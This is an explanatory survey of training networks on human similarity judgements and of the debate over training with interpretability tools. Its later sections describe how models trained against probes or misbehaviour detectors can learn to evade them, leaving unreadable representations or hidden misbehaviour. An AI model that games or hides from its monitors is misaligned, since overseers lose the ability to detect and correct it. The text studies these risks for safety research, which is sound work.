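Adversarial robustness doesn't necessarily make a network more like a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine networks trained on adversarial examples and found that the training had made them less like ordinary networks but no more like macaque visual cortex. The paper also cites studies in which robust networks made different mistakes from people, as measured by Cohen's kappa. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize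 to out of distribution*, however, found that adversarial robustness was the only generalisation measure tested that predicted how well networks matched neurons' responses to natural images. Whether robust networks appear more brain-like may depend on how researchers measure similarity.

A network can also come to behave more like a human without becoming more similar to the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested more than 600 image networks of different sizes. As the networks and their training sets grew, their behaviour kept getting more like that of primates, but their similarity to the brain levelled off at about 0.48 out of 1. A designer who only wants human-like behaviour may therefore get some of it from a larger network, without brain recordings.

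### Training on human judgements of similarity

People's judgements are much easier to collect than recordings from monkeys. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people. The choices covered only 1,854 objects, with one picture of each, which is too few pictures to train a large network on directly. When the researchers tried, the network nearly always became worse at learning new classes from one example each.

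They therefore used the choices to adjust a teacher, the image-text model SigLIP. They kept its weights fixed and learned a matrix and a constant vector that transform its final representation. A penalty on the matrix kept most images close to their original neighbours. Each human choice records only which picture one person picked, so they first used a statistical model to estimate how people's choices would divide among the three possible pairs. They then trained the teacher to match these probabilities. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the maximum of 66.7% set by disagreements between people.

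The teacher then labelled ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs, none of which people had judged. To choose the triplets, the program grouped the photographs by their transformed representations, then drew two from one group and one from another.

Finally, several existing networks, the students, learned to reproduce the teacher's judgements. For each triplet, the similarity S of each pair becomes a probability. For a falcon (f), a parrot (p) and a car (c), leaving out a scaling constant, the probability that the two birds are the most alike is

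P_fp = exp(S_fp) / (exp(S_fp) + exp(S_fc) + exp(S_pc))

If the teacher gives the two birds a similarity of 2 and the other pairs 0, this is 79%, and the other pairs get about 11% each. The loss for the triplet is

L = Σ P_teacher · log(P_teacher / P_student)

where the sum runs over the three pairs. A student that finds all the pairs equally similar has a loss of 0.43, and a student that matches the teacher has a loss of 0. A further penalty keeps the student's weights near their starting values.

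This loss acts on the student's final representation, the one a classifier would use, so the method is not deep supervision in the usual sense. Its gradient also reaches the earlier layers, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found changes throughout one network, but these grew larger towards the end. A test of how similar small, distorted image patches look used only the first five layers, and the effects there were generally very small. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a network can learn from human judgements than about supervising its middle layers.

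To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. "Broad" triplets showed three different kinds of thing, and "fine" triplets showed three pictures from one category. The table gives each student's agreement with the majority choice. The student in the middle column learned from the same teacher without the adjustment to human judgements.

| Student and type of triplet | Before | Unadjusted teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
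|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on ImageNet labels), broad | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B, fine | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels), broad | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2, fine | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP (trained on captioned images), broad | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| SigLIP, fine | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 61.9% of broad triplets and 65.9% of fine ones, so the students matched the majority more often than individual people did on broad triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that reads text and images, scored 61.3% on both types without this training.

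The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. Before training, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and people's response times on broad triplets was at most 0.18. Afterwards it was between about 0.4 and 0.5.

The changes make intuitive sense. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After training, they were closer to other animals.

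### How much came from people

The table separates the effect of the human judgements from the effect of learning from a strong teacher. For ViT-B, learning from the unadjusted teacher accounts for about 20 of the 32 points gained on broad triplets. For DINOv2, it reduced agreement, so the whole improvement comes from the human judgements.

The judgements also affected what the network treated as similar within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-B, one trained with the adjusted teacher and one with the unadjusted teacher, and picked 200 pairs of pictures on which they disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents of each pair were, ignoring superficial features such as colour. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the version trained with the adjusted teacher and at −0.12 with those in the other. Choosing pairs by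 disagreement exaggerates the difference between the two versions, but it shows which version is closer to people when the two differ.

Human judgements contributed much less to practical performance. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that much of this improvement came from the teacher and the training method, since students of a teacher without the human adjustment did nearly as well. The adjustment added a small but statistically significant gain, with improvements in 80 of 110 comparisons.

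The method also improved robustness. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points and a maximum of 9.5. Across six variants of the ImageNet test, the average gain was 2.6 points, though SigLIP became slightly worse on corrupted images and on artistic depictions of objects, such as sketches.

In another test, the kinds of object changed between training and testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then be tested on poodles. Every student improved, and on one dataset some beat the teacher. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that the human judgements mattered more than the teacher in this test. This evidence is weak because a student can outperform its teacher for other reasons, such as its own earlier training.

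### Can people forecast what a network will do?

Even a network that behaved like a typical person would sometimes surprise people. On broad triplets, a network that always made the majority choice would agree with a new person's choice only about 62% of the time, so people who predicted its answers from their own choices would be wrong more than a third of the time. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures, so a network fitted to average judgements may be harder for some people to anticipate than for others.

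A network can also be predictable without resembling people. Suppose one bird classifier is right 90% of the time and its errors follow no pattern anyone can see. Another is right only 70% of the time, but its only mistake is calling every bird in fog a gull. Someone who knows this can predict all of the second network's answers, but not which of the first network's answers will be wrong.

Testing predictability therefore requires asking people for forecasts. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote system prompts, which are standing instructions for a model, and predicted how strongly a chatbot given those prompts would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared the predictions with measurements of the corresponding directions in the model's activations. For empathy, the correlation was 0.68, so people were fairly good at telling which prompts would produce more of it. But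 their predictions were biased, which correlation doesn't measure. If someone predicts 8, 9 and 10 for three prompts and the true values are 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is too high by 3. The measurements also came from inside the model, so they may not match how empathetic its replies seemed to readers.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) gives a more general definition, developed for language models that reason before answering. The forecaster is given a model's answer to one prompt and must predict a statistic of the model's answers to related prompts, such as how often the answer changes when details of the prompt change. The paper argues that people's trust in a model depends on their ability to make such forecasts.

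Neither study compares a network trained on human concepts with an ordinary one, but the definition suggests a way to do so with birds. Birdwatchers could see a network's answer for a robin on grass and predict how often the answer would change if the same robin appeared in other places. Only some of them would also see the concept values, and they should predict better if the values make the network easier to anticipate. Many birdwatchers who don't see the values would probably predict that the background makes no difference. The experiment with shuffled backgrounds suggests that they would often be wrong about both kinds of network, though less often about the bottlenecks.

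## The objection that training on interpretability undermines it

Birdwatchers can use concept values to anticipate a network's answers only if the values reflect how it reaches those answers. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, doubt that training on such values helps. They argue that if training rewards a network for looking understandable, its appearance is no longer evidence that anyone understands it.

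### Two proposals for building human concepts in

Alignment researchers have also proposed this kind of training. One proposal came up in a discussion of the ELK prize, a competition for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the standard example, a model guards a diamond in a vault, and a robber may fool the cameras without fooling the model. The proposed loss term would favour models whose hidden layers people find easy to study. A model with units for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score better than one whose units matched no familiar concepts.

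A participant in the discussion replied that if the loss term rewards interesting findings, the model will just have units designed to look interesting. People would want those units to take part in the computation, but the participant knew of no good way to define that. The scheme might work if the people studying the units were skilled enough, but then its success would be due mostly to progress in interpretability. The participant also raised a harder case, in which the most efficient way to do a task is completely alien to people. To stay competitive, a developer would then need an understandable version of the alien model that performed just as well.

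*A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI* starts from OpenAI's discovery that a language model can describe what a unit responds to. A language model can also predict, from the description alone, how active the unit should be on a new input. The paper proposes using those predictions as training targets. A language model describes every unit in the first layer, and training pushes each unit's activations towards those predicted from its description. The designer then freezes that layer, trains the rest of the network on the original task, and repeats the process with the next layer.

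The post presents this as extremely speculative. It would probably reduce performance, and the post suggests limiting the loss by adding units without descriptions, in effect a residual channel. Descriptions based on a few activations may also miss what a unit does. Few of the GPT-2 XL descriptions mentioned earlier were accurate, so training units to match them would change most units greatly. One commenter objected that even a strong correlation between a unit and its description doesn't show what the unit does in the computation.

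### The objection and its versions

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of the objection. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some more aligned thoughts and some unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

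Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, stated this objection as a rule in 2025. He says that developers should train a model only on its output, and not on the techniques people use to study how it produces that output. He calls training on those techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique", because people use them to detect misbehavior, and a model trained on them learns to defeat them.

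*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares repeated training on an interpretability tool to natural selection. This training removes the bad behaviours that the tool catches, but further training for capability creates new ones, and after many rounds those that remain are the ones the tool misses. The post therefore says that nobody should trust the resulting model more than the version that preceded any interpretability training. It also says that developers should run their evaluations on that earlier version and make it as widely available as the new one.

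In its strongest form, the objection is that a loss on a readout can't favour networks that use the readout to compute their answer over networks that produce the same readout but compute the answer some other way. The loss has the same value for both, just as a loss on the output has the same value for every recoding of the hidden layers that leaves the output unchanged. A person who looks only at the readout can't tell the two kinds of network apart either. This form of the objection doesn't assume that anything in the network is trying to hide.

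Models trained against a monitor can indeed come to satisfy it while keeping the behaviour it was there to prevent.

Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule would forbid all deep supervision. Byrnes accepts that no sharp line separates a model with a probe in its loss from one with an auxiliary output head (a side head). But the rule is meant to preserve people's ability to detect misbehaviour, and it isn't obvious that teaching a network the feature "red wing" removes that ability.

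### Labels and detectors

One way to assess this objection is to ask whether a network can lower its loss by changing what is read from its hidden layers without changing how it classifies. Suppose the bird classifier recognises falcons by the bare rock behind them and has a species loss of 0.10 on the training photographs. A version that used beaks would have a species loss of 0.30. The designer builds a detector that outputs 1 when it detects reliance on rock and 0 otherwise, and adds half of that output to the loss.

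| Network | Species loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on rock, and the detector finds it | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Relies on beaks | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Relies on rock, and the detector misses it | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The network with the lowest total still relies on rock. Multiplying the penalty by 20 would raise the first total to 10.10 and leave the other two unchanged, so a heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem.

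Suppose the designer drops the detector and trains a side head on correct labels to predict whether each photograph shows bare rock. The side head's loss is zero if its predictions are right, and the species loss is 0.10 whether the side head reads the same unit as the species score or a separate copy of it. Using a separate copy doesn't reduce the loss, and it takes up capacity. But sharing the unit doesn't reduce the loss either, as in the earlier network with two hidden units, and the labels don't stop the network from relying on rock.

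A readout trained on labels has the lowest loss when it is accurate, because each label depends on the photograph. But the target for a penalised detector is always 0, so the loss is lowest when the detector finds nothing, even if there is something to find.

This also changes the effect of retraining the readout. In concept supervision, the side head learns alongside the network, and both lower the loss by making the concept easier to read. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses the opposite case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), where a developer uses a probe to penalise a model. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, Nanda expects the model to end up with representations that probes can't easily read. He is less worried about a frozen probe, because people can probably train a new one afterwards.

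Even when the labels are correct and the concepts are harmless, training can still reward a network for making its features less interpretable. A concept bottleneck forces the network to compute its output from the same concept values that people read. But this rewards leakage, in which those values also carry task information unrelated to the concepts they are named for. Adding a residual channel gives that information a separate path, but the output can then depend on computation that the concept values don't show.

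The two forum proposals differ in the same way. A score for interesting findings does nothing to close the gap, because it rewards the impression the units make on people. Layers of described units are better protected, because the main loss doesn't act on the units while they learn to match their descriptions, and freezing stops it from changing them afterward. If every unit in the layer has a description, later layers must also use those units. However, later layers can still exploit small differences in the units' values, and extra units without descriptions would let them bypass the described ones.

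Interchange intervention training comes closest to ensuring that a network uses the features it displays, since its loss depends on the output after hidden activations are swapped between inputs. A network that displayed features without using them would do badly on this loss, at least for the kinds of swap used in training. Steerling-8B can still have unused concepts, but its exact split of each score reveals them, because a concept that takes no part in the final calculation contributes zero.

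### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models. He allows an exception if interpretability ever becomes thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, but he considers this unlikely. He defends training on interpretability for a different kind of system, one modelled on the human brain.

People feel compassion when they see a friend suffering, and also when they only believe that a friend far away is suffering. Byrnes infers from this that the brain's innate reward system can respond to particular activations inside a learned model of the world. If so, evolution has already built something like a probe connected to a reward, and compassion usually survives a lifetime of learning.

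He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, a plan activates a set of beliefs, and desires are weights that turn those beliefs into a score. Suppose a plan would earn someone money but hurt a friend. The beliefs "I get paid" and "my friend is hurt" then both have the value 1. If their weights are 2 and −3, the plan scores −1 and the person rejects it.

In the brain, prediction errors change the beliefs, and rewards change the weights. A readout of "my friend is hurt" can therefore affect the reward, and the reward can change the −3, but it can't directly change the 1, because no gradient runs from the reward back into the beliefs that the readout depends on. Byrnes writes that "The loop doesn't close," but in a language model it does, because the same training signal can update all the weights.

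A sequential concept bottleneck has a similar structure, because its concept predictor is trained without the label loss. On the knee X-rays, sequential bottlenecks leaked much less than joint ones, which supports part of Byrnes's argument. However, the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s shows that some leakage remains.

Byrnes acknowledged a related weakness in a correction dated 13 February 2026. Suppose the reward depends on a deception probe, and the system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that doesn't. The reward won't directly create the second plan, but if the system tries it, the reward will make it more common. Byrnes still considers this setup much less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model, and he calls it a research direction that might not work at all.

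One commenter suggested a simpler explanation for compassion, that its readout is robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful in many ways. Byrnes replied that this usefulness protects the model but not the readout, because a person can understand perfectly well that someone is angry and still have unintentionally learned to avoid the reaction this would normally trigger. Another commenter doubted that the brain has such a readout for anything as complicated as other people's mental states.

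Other commenters looked for ways to get the same separation in artificial networks. One suggested that gradient routing, which restricts some training updates to chosen weights, might be used to apply a probe's rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist and that creating them might make the model less capable. Another suggestion was to leave the weights alone and have a program improve the model's prompt. People would read the prompt only once it was finished, then edit it or start again, so the program would get no feedback along the way that it could learn to evade.

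A third suggestion was to keep recomputing the probe from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and to backpropagate through that calculation, so that the probe follows any shift in the representations. Its proposer conceded that the model might encode the difference in a form that no linear probe can read. When the same idea came up in the discussion of Nanda's post, Nanda replied that repeatedly refreshing the probe puts pressure on whether probes can read the representations at all.

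### The dispute over Goodfire

The argument became more practical in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two Goodfire founders. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out a plan to use interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example.

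McGrath's illustration is a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts teaches a model both the mathematics and the voice. Goodfire breaks the update down using the features of a sparse autoencoder. If aₜ is a feature's activation at token t, f its vector and gₜ the gradient there, the feature's share of the update is

average over tokens of aₜ · (f · gₜ)

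The features have descriptions, so a person could see that the text promotes pirate speech, transitional phrases that begin with "So", and encouraging language. The aim is to let the person, or a language model following written principles, keep the mathematics and reject the rest.

McGrath says simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails. Training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns to produce it another way. Methods such as PCGrad, which also remove part of a gradient, may have the same problem. He says other algorithms avoid it by "not fighting backprop", and lists gradient routing among his inspirations.

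The next day, Satya Benson asked in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) whether the company was managing the risks properly, and whether choosing among the components of a gradient was different from training against a detector. One commenter answered that it was, but only if people could identify and correctly interpret every component. They can't, so training pressure shifts to the parts they don't understand. This is a serious problem for any incomplete decomposition, including Steerling-8B's, where a large share of each score may come from unnamed concepts. The objection is weaker if the unwanted lesson is only a side effect, because a model can learn the mathematics without finding a new way to talk like a pirate.

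McGrath concedes that a model trained directly against a probe will learn to fool it, but claims that fairly simple changes have prevented this in Goodfire's experiments. The company's main example is a method for reducing hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, provided the labels by checking claims with web searches. Two probes find doubtful claims in Gemma's answers. Gemma then has to keep, retract or correct each claim, and two more probes grade its retractions and corrections.

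Those grades, multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text, so the model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, only by changing what it writes. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the work, about 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

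The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The rest came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer, which contributed about 13 points by fixing claims and about 35 by making later errors less likely. Gemma without training against the probes, but with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so more than half of the 58% reduction doesn't depend on that training.

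The more important result for this dispute is that the reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's own activations. Goodfire concludes that, in this setup, training could change the model's behaviour much more easily than its representations. This is good evidence that basing a reward on a probe doesn't always ruin the probe. But using a frozen copy had removed the most direct reason for the activations to change, and the model had an easy alternative to hallucinating because it could always retract a claim it was unsure of. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour that brings a large reward and has no good substitute.

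In a small student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, performance collapsed. A probe's accuracy on the answers a model already gives therefore doesn't show that the probe is safe to use as a training target.

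The two sides argued with each other in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a forum thread. One critic described Goodfire as a company built on measuring misalignment with interpretability and then training against the measurement. Goodfire's essay criticises the usual cycle of training a model, evaluating it and adjusting the training, but the critic regards that cycle as one of the best assurances that nobody has optimised a model's internals to look good.

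McGrath answered that he would endorse such training in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only with a strong solution for keeping a valid test. He also thought the leading AI companies would make poor customers, since they are few and could easily develop the methods themselves. But he would not rule out selling to them, because Goodfire might offer them monitoring tools and because a method that passed every test would do no good unless someone used it. The critic called McGrath's condition a substantial update and agreed that the size of these effects is worth measuring, but doubted that a company with Goodfire's commercial interests should do the measuring.

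They also disagreed about how much the plan matters to the business. McGrath confirmed another commenter's view that the plan is one of several directions and not crucial to profits. Goodfire's funding announcement lists the "intentional design" of models as the first of two primary uses of its platform. Both statements can be true, but the announcement explains why critics thought the essay described what the company intends to sell.

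### Keeping one test out of training

Nanda thinks the research is reasonable regardless of one's view of Goodfire. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid training on measures of internals if training on measures of behaviour is acceptable. He also argues that training usually finds the easiest solution. In the example with rock and beaks, the network that escapes the detector has a loss 0.20 lower than the one that learns beaks. If the difference were only 0.01, learning beaks might well be easier than escaping, and even a fairly weak detector could be enough.

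The main reply to Nanda is that training on a model's activations leaves developers with nothing deeper to check. If they train on its behaviour, they can still inspect its written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or the signs may have become unreadable. The critic who makes this reply also expects AI companies to use any technique that seems to work until someone proves that it does harm, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm.

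Nanda responds that interpretability consists of many tools, and that training might ruin linear probes but leave others intact. Nobody yet knows how often breaking one tool breaks others. He adds that people may be overrating what they could lose, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector for language models.

McGrath proposes training with interpretability tools that need little compute and testing with slower, more powerful ones. He admits that this works only to the extent that the two sets of tools really differ, and that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent features. If a model stopped fitting that assumption, all of those tools could fail at once.

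A designer who supervises harmless concepts can more easily hold back a test. For example, a designer who trains a layer on labels for "red wing" can leave swaps between photographs out of the training and use them only to test the finished network. If the training included swaps, the designer could still cover the bird's wing as a new test.
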